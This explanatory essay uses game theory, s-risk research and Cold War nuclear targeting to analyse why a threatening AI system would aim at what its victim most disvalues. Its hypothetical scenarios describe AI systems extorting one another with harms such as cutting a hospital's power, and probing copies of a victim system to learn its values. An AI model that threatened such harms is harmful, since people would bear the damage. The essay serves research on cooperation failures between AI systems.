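# Why threats between AI systems target what the victim most disvalues

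## What a threat is and how it differs from malice and from trade

A threat is an announcement that one will do harm unless someone else meets a demand. People and states make threats, and some researchers expect that powerful AI systems with conflicting goals could threaten one another. An AI system that hated nobody could still have a reason to threaten terrible harm, because a threat works by giving its target something it wants to avoid. If the target is an AI system that protects people, the threatened harm may be harm to people.

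An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a government or a program. The threatener is the agent that makes a threat, and the demand is what the threatener wants done. The victim is the agent whose choice the threatener is trying to change, and need not be the one who gets hurt. When a kidnapper demands a ransom from a family, the family is the victim in this sense, although the captive is in danger.

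Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a higher number to outcomes the agent prefers. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Disvalue is how bad an outcome is for a given agent, as judged by that agent's goals. Neither utility nor disvalue implies feeling. A program that schedules trains could have a utility function that counts every late train as minus one, and late trains would then have disvalue for the program whether or not it can feel anything. An outcome can have enormous disvalue for one agent and none for another, and agents that make threats exploit this difference.

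### Alice and Bob

Tobias Baumann, who writes on risks of large-scale suffering, gives a small example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. Baumann assumes that utility is linear in money for both of them, so each dollar matters as much as the one before and the dollar amounts can stand in for utilities.

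Alice moves first and decides whether to make the threat. Bob then pays or refuses, and if he refuses, Alice decides whether to press the button. A companion piece, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, gives the results in numbers:

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat, or Bob refuses and she lets the matter drop | $10,000 | $10,000 |
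| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Alice gains nothing from Bob's ruin, since pressing the button destroys his $10,000 and costs her $500. Together they would then own $9,500, compared with $20,000 if Bob pays. Pressing the button gives each of them their worst result, so Alice makes the threat hoping she will never have to decide whether to carry it out. Bob has some reason to doubt that she would press it after he refuses, because by then pressing it can't get her the $1,000.

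### Extortion and trade

Extortion is a threat, made to obtain something, to do harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do. Alice's threat is a clear case, but its payoffs resemble those of trade. The second and third rows of the table show that if Bob pays, Alice is $1,500 better off than if she presses the button, and Bob is $9,000 better off. They have $10,500 of joint benefit to divide, much as the buyer and seller of a house divide the difference between what it is worth to each of them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats the payoffs of extortion as equivalent to those of bargaining over gains from trade.

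*Factors of extortion scenarios* defines both trade and extortion relative to a "default option", roughly what would have happened otherwise. In a trade, both sides change what they do and both end up better off than under the default. In extortion, one side threatens to push the other below the default unless the other hands over money, time or some other resource. The default for Alice and Bob is the first row of the table, and Bob falls below it even when he pays.

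A shopkeeper who tells a customer to pay the asking price or leave is also announcing a consequence, and hard bargaining consists largely of such announcements. But the customer who leaves is back where he started, whereas Bob may be left with nothing if he refuses. Game theorists call what each side gets if bargaining fails the disagreement point. In ordinary trade it is the same as the default, but Alice's button lowers it to $9,500 for her and nothing for Bob. A rough test for a threat is therefore whether the party under pressure would prefer that the other had no means of carrying it out. Bob would much rather Alice had no button, but the customer doesn't wish that the shopkeeper had no goods.

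Threats and trades also differ in how other people respond to them. A trader who closes a good deal attracts more offers of the same kind, while a victim who pays attracts more threats, so giving in to Alice may cost well over $1,000. For the same reason, people try to arrange trades but also try to avoid being worth threatening, for instance by building up knowledge instead of money, since a threatener can't take knowledge from them.

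Extortion need not be unfair, since one can extort fair treatment from somebody. Depending on what one takes as the default, many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion, because the boycotters imposed losses on businesses to change how those businesses behaved.

### Retaliation and deterrence

Retaliation, like pressing Alice's button, lowers the utility of both sides, but it responds to something harmful or uncooperative that the other side has done. Deterrence uses the prospect of retaliation to prevent the harmful act. In a deterrent threat, the threatener demands that the other side refrain from something. Scholars of international relations call a threat "compellent" when the threatener demands that the other side do something, such as hand over $1,000.

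Suppose that Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and that he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that this is the same as a situation in which Bob has no button and Alice's costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000 (the example lets him go into debt). To demand the same $1,000, Alice must now risk far more of her own money. Similarly, neither side in the Cold War could sensibly demand money by threatening a nuclear strike, because each could destroy the other.

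Bob's announcement that he will press his button if Alice presses hers meets the definition of a threat as well as Alice's does, but most people would condemn hers and excuse his. *Factors of extortion scenarios* attributes this more to practical reasons than to any deep difference between the acts. Most agents are worse off in a world where extortion is possible, so they have reason to condemn the practice. By contrast, the possibility of retaliation can leave most of them better off, because it keeps people cooperating. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by cheating in any single round, although both do better if neither cheats. A player who copies the opponent's previous move, a strategy called tit-for-tat, punishes cheating in the next round and so can keep both players cooperating.

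People's approval of retaliation doesn't make it less harmful. Baumann focuses on extortion for simplicity but considers retaliatory threats comparably worrisome. That seems right, because if Bob presses his button, the money is lost whichever kind of threat he made.

### Why people dispute the default

These distinctions depend heavily on the default, which is hard to define. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls the notion vague but suggests it could be defined as what an agent would have done if it were only maximising its own utility. This definition has to exclude attempts to put pressure on the other side, since Alice's threat is itself a way of pursuing her own utility. With that exclusion, it works well for her case, because she would not spend $500 on pressing the button if she had nothing to gain from Bob's fear.

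It does worse with laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would by default walk past a drowning stranger. Relative to that default, the law threatens to penalize him unless he spends time helping, which is technically extortion. But nearly everyone gains from living under such a law, and one could equally describe it as a trade in which each person promises help in return for the same promise from others.

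Each side in a dispute has an incentive to choose the default that favors it. When a company's management wants to cut wages, for example, the union may argue that the default is decent pay, because that is the company's long-standing policy. Management may answer that the default is a profitable company, and that pay can be expected to fall in a declining industry. Management might then announce that it will close a plant unless the workers accept less. This is extortion if the default is an open plant at current wages and management would have no other reason to close it, but it is an offer to save the plant if the plant was going to close anyway. If the two sides reach a partial agreement, it is unclear whether that agreement becomes the default for the next round of talks.

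The same difficulty was central to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The American government assumed that Cuba would hold no nuclear missiles, and saw the Soviet Union as departing from that default. To the Soviet government, the default was that a country could station missiles on its allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Negotiators also try to shift the default on purpose. An envoy who says with regret that he may be unable to hold back his own army presents an attack as something that will happen by default, so that the concession he wants looks like something given in return for a favour.

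The distinction is still meaningful. Alice's case is clear under any reasonable default, and once two parties have settled on a default, even an imperfect one, each can adjust its expectations to it. If they haven't settled on one, each can sincerely believe it is the victim and see the other's retaliation as a new threat.

### Malice, indifference and strategy

An agent acts from malice when harm is its goal. A malicious Alice would pay the $500 to ruin Bob even if he had already sent her the money.

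Harm comes from indifference when it is a side effect of something else the agent wants. An indifferent Alice would press a button that earned her more than it cost her, regardless of what it did to Bob's savings.

Harm is strategic when an agent uses it, or the prospect of it, to pressure someone. Alice is acting strategically in the example, since Bob's ruin is useful to her only because he wants to avoid it.

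Writers on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) usually draw the main line between intended and unintended harm. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, separates "incidental" suffering, a by-product of efficient ways to reach some goal, from "agential" suffering, which somebody inflicts on purpose. He uses factory farming as a present-day example of the incidental mechanism, though not of the astronomical scale. His agential category includes sadism, hatred between groups and the urge to punish, as well as the possibility that parties to an escalating war would threaten worst-case outcomes to make the other side yield. This grouping makes sense if the question is whether anyone intends the harm, but it puts threats in the same category as sadism, even though a sadist wants the suffering itself and a calculating threatener wants the other side to yield. DiGiovanni, in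 *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, separates the two, noting that AI systems that fail to reach a compromise might create disvalue as a tactic even if none of them wants harm for its own sake.

The motive also affects which harm occurs. An indifferent agent causes harm as a side effect of its projects, without choosing the harm for being bad. A strategic agent has to choose the harm based on the victim's values, because threatening something the victim does not mind gives the victim no reason to comply.

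If Alice hated Bob enough to press the button anyway, pressing it would be her default, and her offer to hold off for $1,000 would leave both of them better off than that default. Under the definition of extortion, her offer would therefore be a trade. Few people would want to call it one, which suggests that defining the default only by what the agent would otherwise have done misses part of what people object to in extortion. The problem does not arise for an agent without malice.

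### Where the concern arose

The worry about threats between AI systems took shape in work on s-risks at the Foundational Research Institute, a small research group that began in July 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center on Long-Term Risk*. The group renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, explaining that its old name had come to seem confusing and too grand for its work (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

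Early work on how AI might cause suffering focused mostly on indifference. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, described an AI system outside human control as a powerful but "morally indifferent" process that might produce suffering while pursuing unrelated goals. It might run vast numbers of worker programs capable of suffering, or simulate evolution in enough detail that the simulated animals could feel. Gloor also raised the possibility that AI systems expanding through space from different origins would meet and fight over resources. None of these scenarios involves a system that is trying to produce suffering.

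The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) lists strategic harm as a separate item. It adds that in a conflict between a compassionate faction and one without compassion, threatening to bring about bad states of affairs could serve as an extortion tactic. (The article dates from September 2016 but was edited until August 2019, so this remark may be a later addition.) On this account, one side has something to threaten because the other is compassionate. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) gives a more concrete version, in which an AI system might create minds and mistreat them, or threaten to, to blackmail other agents.

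These arguments were made about systems that did not exist at the time, and Baumann calls his own scenarios informed guesses. DiGiovanni mentions two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents would have better things to do with the future than fill it with suffering. The first reason counts against every scenario of this kind. The second is weaker against threats than against malice, because an agent that doesn't want suffering can still threaten to cause it when dealing with someone who wants to prevent it.

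By January 2020, Clifton had set out a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, for preventing failures of cooperation between AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton counts extortion, and especially the carrying out of threats, among these failures because both sides could have done better by settling. The victim suffers the harm, while the threatener uses resources to inflict it and may face retaliation. Economists and political scientists find war puzzling for much the same reason, so Clifton draws on the literature on bargaining between states to study when rational agents make such threats and when they carry them out.

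## How a threatener chooses what to threaten

A threatener who could do several kinds of harm has reason to pick the one its victim would give up most to avoid. To see how much that is, take a victim who must either meet a demand or refuse it. Let *d* be the cost of meeting the demand, *h* the threatened harm, and *q* the probability that the threatener would carry out the threat after a refusal, all as the victim judges them. Paying costs the victim *d* for certain. Refusing costs it *h* with probability *q*, an expected loss of *q* × *h*. A victim who wants to keep its expected loss low will pay when

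*q* × *h* > *d*

The most a threatener can demand is therefore just under *q* × *h*, and for a given *q* it rises in proportion to *h*. If Bob thinks there is one chance in five that Alice would press her button and destroy his $10,000, refusing has an expected cost of $2,000 and he should pay the $1,000 she demands. If he puts the chance at one in twenty, refusing has an expected cost of only $500 and he should refuse. (Any further threats that paying would attract add to *d*.)

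In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture from 1959, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg described a similar game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Because the payoffs are subjective estimates, he concluded that successful blackmail is an art and that logic alone can't settle how to do it.

The condition doesn't include the threatener's own opinion of the harm. The economist Thomas Schelling bases his account of coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence* on this feature. Force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, because it doesn't depend on what the other side wants. A threat of pain works only if the victim wants to avoid the pain, so whoever makes it has to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him." A driver who hogs the road is in effect threatening other drivers with damage to their cars,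 and Schelling points out that this would not work against an unmanned vehicle.

### Three harms and two victims

Suppose that an AI system can erase an archive, ground a fleet of delivery drones or cut the power to a hospital, all equally easily. It wants something from another AI system, which was built to look after patients. The victim assigns a disvalue of 20 to losing the archive, 60 to grounding the drones and 500 to cutting the hospital's power, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that the threatener would carry out any threat. The threatener can therefore demand up to 2 by threatening the archive, 6 by threatening the drones and 50 by threatening the hospital.

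Now replace the victim with a system built to preserve records, and leave everything about the threatener as it was:

| Threatened harm | Disvalue for the patient-care system | Most it would pay | Disvalue for the record-keeping system | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the archive | 20 | 2 | 500 | 50 |
| Ground the drones | 60 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Cut the hospital's power | 500 | 50 | 20 | 2 |

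The best target changes from the hospital to the archive, although the threatener's abilities, costs and goals stay the same. It doesn't have to care about patients or records in either case. It could even slightly prefer to keep the hospital running, as long as it cared more about being paid 50 instead of 6.

The comparison holds only if *q* is the same for all three harms. A victim may doubt an extreme threat more than a moderate one. If the patient-care system thought there was less than a 1.2% chance that the threatener would cut the power, it would pay more to protect the drones than to prevent the power cut. The figure of 50 is also correct only if paying keeps the hospital safe. If the victim thought there was a 6% chance of a power cut even after it paid, paying would reduce the risk by only four percentage points, and the threatener could demand only 20. Schelling treats the assurance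 that compliance will avert the harm as part of the threat, because someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to comply.

Agents on the same side can also disvalue the same event very differently. Early in the bombing of London in 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. Schelling notes that the bombs were pure violence to the people under them, but to Churchill and the government they were a cause of inefficiency because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. A few casualties were not going to change Churchill's decisions, so an attacker who wanted to change them would have had to threaten something that mattered more to him.

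When the Persians wanted some Ionian cities to abandon their allies, they told their envoys to offer assurances first and, if those failed, to describe exactly what would follow defeat. In the passage of Herodotus that Schelling quotes, these threats included slavery for the citizens, castration for their sons and deportation to Bactria for their daughters. The threats were useful because the people hearing them were parents, even though the Persians gained little directly from any particular one.

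### Baumann's three ratios

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* compares the stakes on each side by means of three ratios. With the numbers for Alice and Bob, they come out as follows:

| Ratio | Calculation | Value | Favors the threatener when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain if the victim pays, divided by its loss from carrying out the threat | 1,000 / 500 | 2 | above 1 |
| Victim's cost of paying, divided by its further loss from refusing | 1,000 / 9,000 | 0.11 | below 1 |
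| Threat ratio: harm to the victim divided by cost to the threatener | 10,000 / 500 | 20 | above 1 |

The further loss in the second row is $9,000 because Bob would still have that much after paying. Baumann offers the thresholds as a rule of thumb and expects extortion to work well only if all three ratios favor the threatener. A Cold War threat to launch a nuclear attack unless paid would have failed on the first ratio alone, because the threatener had so much to lose from retaliation.

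The first two ratios can also be read as odds. Bob should pay if he thinks the probability that Alice would press the button is above 0.1, or odds of 0.11 to 1. That threshold would be 0.001 if she demanded only $10, and 0.9 if she demanded $9,000. If Alice will press the button whenever Bob refuses, the threat is worth making when the probability that he pays is above one in three. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, that probability would have to be above five in six.

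When the demand is for money, so that Alice gains exactly what Bob pays, the threat ratio equals the first ratio multiplied by one plus the inverse of the second, which here is 2 × (1 + 9) = 20. If the first ratio is above 1 and the second is below 1, the threat ratio is above 2, so Baumann's third condition follows from the first two.

The threat ratio is still useful because it doesn't depend on the size of the demand. It shows whether any demand would satisfy the other two conditions. With her $500 button, Alice can demand anything between $500 and $5,000. If the button cost her $6,000, the threat ratio would be 1.67, which passes Baumann's test, but no demand would work. She would have to demand more than $6,000 to make the risk worthwhile and less than $5,000 to keep the second ratio below 1. For threats of this kind, 2 is therefore a better threshold than 1.

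The threat ratio also requires a common unit, because it divides one agent's loss by another's. The other two ratios each compare a single agent's gains and losses, so the units of that agent's utility don't matter. Alice's and Bob's losses can be compared only because both are measured in dollars. Two AI systems with unrelated goals would first need to measure their losses in something they could exchange, such as computing time.

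### Nash's bargaining model with threats

So far the demand has been fixed in advance, but in a negotiation the two sides also have to settle how much changes hands. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement when the disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if negotiations fail, is already known. The sides choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended the theory to negotiations that involve threats. Each side first declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and the two declarations fix the disagreement point from which they then bargain.

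The result is simple if payoffs are transferable, meaning that the sides can pass utility to each other one for one, as Alice and Bob can with money. Let *S* be the total that sides A and B can share if they agree, and let *a* and *b* be their payoffs at the disagreement point. If A receives *x*, then B receives *S* − *x*, and the product of their gains is (*x* − *a*)(*S* − *x* − *b*). This is largest when the two gains are equal, which gives

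A's share = (*S* + *a* − *b*) / 2

If A and B have 100 to share and neither gets anything without an agreement, each gets 50. If A threatens an action that would leave A with −5 and B with −45 should they fail to agree, A's share rises to (100 − 5 + 45) / 2 = 70 without A carrying out the threat. B accepts the remaining 30 because both sides are then 75 better off than they would be without an agreement.

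A's own cost matters because A also wants to avoid a breakdown. The more a breakdown would cost A, the more A will concede to prevent one. A threat increases A's share by half of the harm to B minus half of the cost to A, so the best threat is the one that maximizes harm minus cost:

| A's threat | Cost to A | Harm to B | Harm minus cost | Split (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50/50 |
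| Mild and almost free | 1 | 20 | 19 | 59.5/40.5 |
| Severe and cheap | 5 | 45 | 40 | 70/30 |
| Most severe, but expensive | 30 | 60 | 30 | 65/35 |

A needs a threat with a large absolute difference between B's loss and its own. It therefore does best with neither the threat that would hurt both sides most nor the mild one, which has the highest threat ratio, at 20. Shared values make such a difference harder to find, because a harm that B dreads would also hurt A. When every available threat would hurt A equally, as in the example of the hospital and the archive, the rule reduces to choosing whatever B disvalues most.

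Suppose B also threatens that, if talks fail, it will do something that lowers B's payoff by 10 and A's by 30, in addition to whatever A does. The disagreement payoffs become −35 and −55, and the split moves back to 60/40. A wants *a* − *b* to be as large as possible and B wants it to be as small as possible, so their interests are directly opposed when they choose threats, even though both want an agreement.

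Nash's model assumes that threats are binding, so if talks fail, A spends 5 on hurting B and gets nothing in return. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) analyzes a version without commitment, in which the sides take turns making offers and the talks may break down at any point. Its results differ from Nash's, and it recovers his only by adding assumptions. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) argues that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the players can sign contracts and go on dealing with each other indefinitely. The formula for A's share is therefore best read as what a threat would be worth if the victim were sure that A would carry it out.

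### The coco value

With transferable payoffs, the rival theories of bargaining with threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, give the same solution (Kalai and Kalai, 2013, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*). It is called the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) credits Lloyd Shapley with an equivalent formula, which the Kalais found independently and named.

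Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate the coco value with two hot-dog vendors. The beach has 200 customers a day and the airport has 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place. Their daily profits, with the first vendor's listed first, are:

| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
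|---|---|---|
| **First vendor at the airport** | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| **First vendor at the beach** | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and make $400 between them. They would make $680 if the second vendor went to the airport, but that vendor would then earn only $80 and would need compensation. The Kalais split the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the vendors act as a team and share the highest total equally, which gives them $340 each. In the competitive part, each cares only about being ahead of the other, and the best strategy for both is to go to the beach, where the first vendor is $200 ahead. Half of that difference is added to the first vendor's share and subtracted from the second's, so the final payoffs are $440 and $240. The first vendor therefore pays the second $160 a day to stay at the airport.

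Neither vendor has to do anything spiteful, since each would go to the beach anyway without a deal. The formula uses only the payoffs at the disagreement point, so it treats ordinary competition and extortion alike. A vendor that could burn down the other's cart would just have a better disagreement point.

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the theory to any number of players, and their examples show how much a player can gain from being able to harm others. In one example, four players each receive 1 unless the first player blocks the deal, in which case everyone gets nothing. The solution gives the first player 1.5 and the others 0.83 each. If blocking would impose an additional loss on the first player, that player's share falls by a quarter of the loss, reaching the equal share of 1 when the loss is 2.

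In a similar example with very many people, a regulator whose approval everyone needs has a position worth 25% of total output. That value would fall to about 6% if the regulator expected a punishment equal to half the output lost by a refusal. Two regulators who must both approve have positions worth 42% in total, but only 8.5% if approval from either one is enough, because each can approve what the other refuses.

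The Kalais present the coco value partly as a guide for a fair arbiter. One objection to this use is that rewarding players for being able to hurt one another gives them a reason to look for ways to do more harm. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposes alternatives that depend less on threats, but finds them partly unsatisfactory and treats the problem as open. The objection is about which rule agents should adopt, so it doesn't make the coco value a worse prediction of what agents with binding threats would settle for.

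### Learning what the victim values

Nash's 1950 paper assumes that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". A real threatener has to learn what the victim cares about, perhaps from what the victim has said or how it behaves. For example, if the patient-care system spends 30 on a generator that cuts the chance of a power failure at the hospital from 10% to 4%, it must value avoiding a failure at 500 or more, since 30 divided by 0.06 is 500. Spending on protection is especially informative because it is hard to fake. It also shows a threatener where the defenses are, though those defenses may make the protected target harder to attack.

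An AI system's responses to threats might be easier to predict than a person's. Its developer may have published a description of the goals it was meant to have. A threatener with a copy of the system could also present it with thousands of imaginary threats and record which ones it gives in to. This would measure *q* × *h* directly, even if the threatener didn't understand why the system found one outcome worse than another.

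A victim therefore has some reason to conceal its values. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists, among the things that affect whether extortion works, whether the victim can misrepresent what it cares about. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* argues that successful concealment would lower the threat ratio, because the threatener could no longer find the most effective threat. (The article has the second ratio falling as well, but by its own formula a less effective threat makes that ratio rise, which also helps the victim.)

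Concealment has drawbacks. A system that hides its concern for patients will find it harder to ask others to help protect them, or to trade for their safety. And an ignorant threatener won't necessarily make milder threats. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be facing the patient-care system or the record-keeping system. Threatening the drones would get it 6 from either. Threatening the hospital and demanding 50 would work half the time, for an average of 25, so the threatener may well prefer that gamble. The other half of the time, the victim will be the record-keeping system, which will refuse, and the threatener will have to decide whether to cut off a hospital's power to punish a system that hardly minds.

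### Nuclear targeting in the Cold War

In the 1970s and 1980s, American nuclear planners reasoned explicitly about what Soviet leaders valued. The main threat was meant to deter. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union not attack, so *d* was whatever Soviet leaders expected to gain from an attack.

In April 1983 the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential commission on nuclear forces, described deterrence as a set of beliefs in the minds of Soviet leaders, "given their own values and attitudes". In excerpts reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), it warned that concerns that would deter Americans would not necessarily deter them. The commission wanted the United States to be able to destroy missile silos, command bunkers and nuclear weapons stores, which it described as the leaders' tools of control and power. It inferred from the leaders' actions that they valued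 these things most, just as a threatener could infer the patient-care system's values from its generator.

Presidential Directive 59, which Jimmy Carter signed in July 1980, already reflected this thinking. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) reports that the directive aimed an initial American response mainly at "military and control targets". A month before Carter signed it, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told NATO allies that learning their forces along the Chinese border were open to attack should give Soviet leaders pause. Those forces posed little direct danger to the United States, so their value as a target presumably came from Soviet fears of China.

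American officials who agreed on threatening what Soviet leaders valued most disagreed about what that was. At a White House meeting in April 1979, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed that the threat to the Soviet population was what really deterred the leadership. Defense Secretary Harold Brown disagreed, probably because he was inclined to emphasize military and leadership targets. The strongest threat was against cities if the leaders cared most about their people, but against bunkers and missile silos if they cared most about staying in power.

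Soviet values were not the only reason for the choice of targets. International law prohibited directly targeting civilians, although everyone at the meeting understood that strikes on industry would kill them in large numbers. The directive required forces that could fight a nuclear war successfully if deterrence failed, which would have been a reason to aim at military targets whatever the Soviet leaders valued. Planners also wanted limited options because they thought a threat of all-out war was hard to believe, so they were trying to raise *q* as well as *h*. Louis René Beres, who attacked the strategy in his article *Tilting Toward Thanatos*, doubted that the Soviet Union would find threats against military targets any more believable.

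The argument has continued since the Cold War. Payne (2023) contrasts threats against cities with threats against an opponent's forces and tools of power. The latter demand more of a nuclear arsenal because the targets are more numerous and harder to hit. He notes that Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had recently recommended adding population targets to American plans.

The case is good evidence that threateners try to choose targets by the victim's values, and weaker evidence that they can identify those values correctly. A Pentagon review completed in 1978 concluded that Soviet leaders had a concept of victory in nuclear war, and planners chose targets meant to remove any hope of it. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading Soviet specialist, suspected that officials were reading too much into Soviet military writing, and remarked that American military writing could easily give Soviet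 readers the same impression of the United States. He seems to have been right. According to the National Security Archive, historical studies after the Cold War indicate that Soviet military leaders had no working definition of victory and believed that neither side could win.

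## When the worst available harm is a poor threat

The patient-care system would give up the most to protect the hospital, so the hospital was the best thing to threaten. That result assumed that the three harms were equally easy to inflict, that nobody would retaliate, that the threatener knew what the victim valued, and that the victim had something to hand over. If any of these assumptions is false, the threatener may do better with a different target or a smaller threat, or may have no reason to threaten.

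### Choosing the size of a threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives a reason to expect very large threats. Someone who makes a promise has to deliver when it works, but someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only when it fails. If someone threatens to set off a grenade when tear gas would have been enough, and everyone complies, they lose nothing by having threatened more than they needed to.

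The excess matters if bigger threats cost more to carry out and there is a real chance of having to do so. Suppose that Alice can set her button to any strength and that her cost rises in proportion to the damage. She still demands $1,000, and Bob can go into debt:

| Strength | Cost to Alice | Harm to Bob | Alice's gain / her loss | Bob's cost of paying / his further loss | Threat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
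| Quarter | $125 | $2,500 | 8 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Full | $500 | $10,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Triple | $1,500 | $30,000 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 20 |

A stronger setting gives Bob more reason to pay, but at triple strength Alice could lose more than she could gain. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* concludes from this trade-off that threateners won't necessarily choose arbitrarily large threats and calls for a better formal account of how they would choose.

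Schelling's book contains such an account for one case. The threat has a fixed chance *P* of failing whatever its size, perhaps because the message doesn't get through. The threatener can bind itself to carry out the threat with probability *q* after a refusal, and a victim who gets the message believes it. As before, the victim has reason to comply only if *q* × *h* > *d*. If success is worth *g* to the threatener and carrying out the threat costs it *c*, then a threat large enough to work is worth, on average,

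(1 − *P*) × *g* − *P* × *q* × *c*

Once *q* is above *d* / *h*, raising it further doesn't make the victim any more likely to comply, but it increases the threatener's expected loss if the threat fails. The threatener therefore does best with the smallest *q* that still gives the victim reason to comply. Suppose the victim loses 10 by complying and the threatener gains 10, the harm to the victim is 100, the threatener loses 60 by carrying it out, and *P* is one in five. A threatener certain to follow through would lose 4 on average, so it would be better off making no threat. If it threatened a one-in-five chance of the same harm, the victim would still have reason to comply and the threatener would gain 5.6 on average.

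Schelling calls threatening a one-in-five chance of a harm a "fractional" threat, and in his model it is roughly equivalent to threatening a fifth of the harm for certain. The two can be very different for the people at risk. Both threats might target a hospital's power, but a certain two-day cut is milder than a ten-day one, while a one-in-five chance of a ten-day cut leaves the worst outcome possible.

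The model assumes that once a threat passes the threshold, making it bigger doesn't make it more likely to succeed. Schelling compares this to a world where some burglars steal for money and respond to the odds of being caught, while the rest steal for fun and can't be deterred. If burglars instead varied gradually in how easily they were deterred, each increase in the penalty would deter a few more of them, and the threatener would have some reason to make a bigger threat.

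Accidents are another reason for restraint. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver can threaten to crash unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window, but the only way to make this believable is to speed up, and the car may crash before the hitchhiker can react. The driver needs a speed dangerous enough to frighten the hitchhiker but that both will probably survive.

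Competition might still push threateners toward bigger threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers an auction in which several agents threaten the same victim, each with a bigger threat than the last. It tentatively suggests that this would not work well, because a victim who can't satisfy every threatener has more reason to refuse them all.

### Counterthreats and defenses

If Bob has his own button and is certain to press it in return, carrying out the threat would cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. For a demand of $1,000, *Factors of extortion scenarios* calculates that the threat ratio falls from 20 to 4.4 and Alice's gain-to-loss ratio falls from 2 to 0.4. To expect a gain, she now needs more than a five-in-seven chance that Bob will pay, up from one in three.

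Bob still isn't safe, because Alice can demand more. Under the rule of thumb in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, her demand now has to be between $2,500 and $5,500, so $4,000 still passes. To rule out every demand, Bob's button would have to destroy at least $5,000 of Alice's money, assuming it still cost him $1,000.

The counterthreat therefore affects whether Alice makes a threat and how much she asks for. It affects the size of the threat only if Bob would retaliate less against a smaller one. For example, if he would press his button only if Alice ruined him completely, she could threaten to destroy half his savings instead.

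Counterthreats have the same weakness as threats, since Bob gains nothing by pressing his button once his money is gone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. It also warns that an agent preparing a counterthreat may look just like one preparing a threat, and that the exchange may escalate. If Alice and Bob both press their buttons, they lose $13,500 in total, compared with $10,500 if only Alice has a button to press.

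Defenses are more likely to change the target. Suppose the patient-care system can fully protect the hospital (a disvalue of 500) or the delivery drones (60), but not both. If the threatener can see which one it has protected, the system will protect the hospital and the threatener will threaten the drones.

If each side has to commit to a plan without seeing the other's, both need to be unpredictable. *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020), which applies Nash's bargaining theory to cars negotiating over who crosses a junction first, gives the rule that each side should choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. If neither harm has a downside for the threatener, the system protects the hospital 89% of the time and the threatener threatens the drones 89% of the time, because the worst harm is a poor threat when the victim expects it.

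Backups offer similar protection against ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that about 30% of victims pay. The experts it consulted thought that whether a victim pays depends mainly on its finances, backups, policies and insurers' advice.

### When the threatener minds the harm too

A harm that the victim dreads may also be bad for the threatener. Suppose the victim pays half the time, and the threatener carries out one in ten of the threats that the victim refuses. The threatener doesn't mind grounding the drones, but it disvalues a power cut at the hospital at 450, nearly as much as the victim does. Threatening the hospital brings in 50 half the time and carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 450 the other half, for an average gain of 2.5. Threatening the drones brings in 6 half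 the time, for an average gain of 3, so it is now the better choice.

This requires a lot of overlap between what the threatener and the victim disvalue. If the threatener disvalued the power cut at 250, half as much as the victim, it would gain 12.5 on average by threatening the hospital, which would still be the best target.

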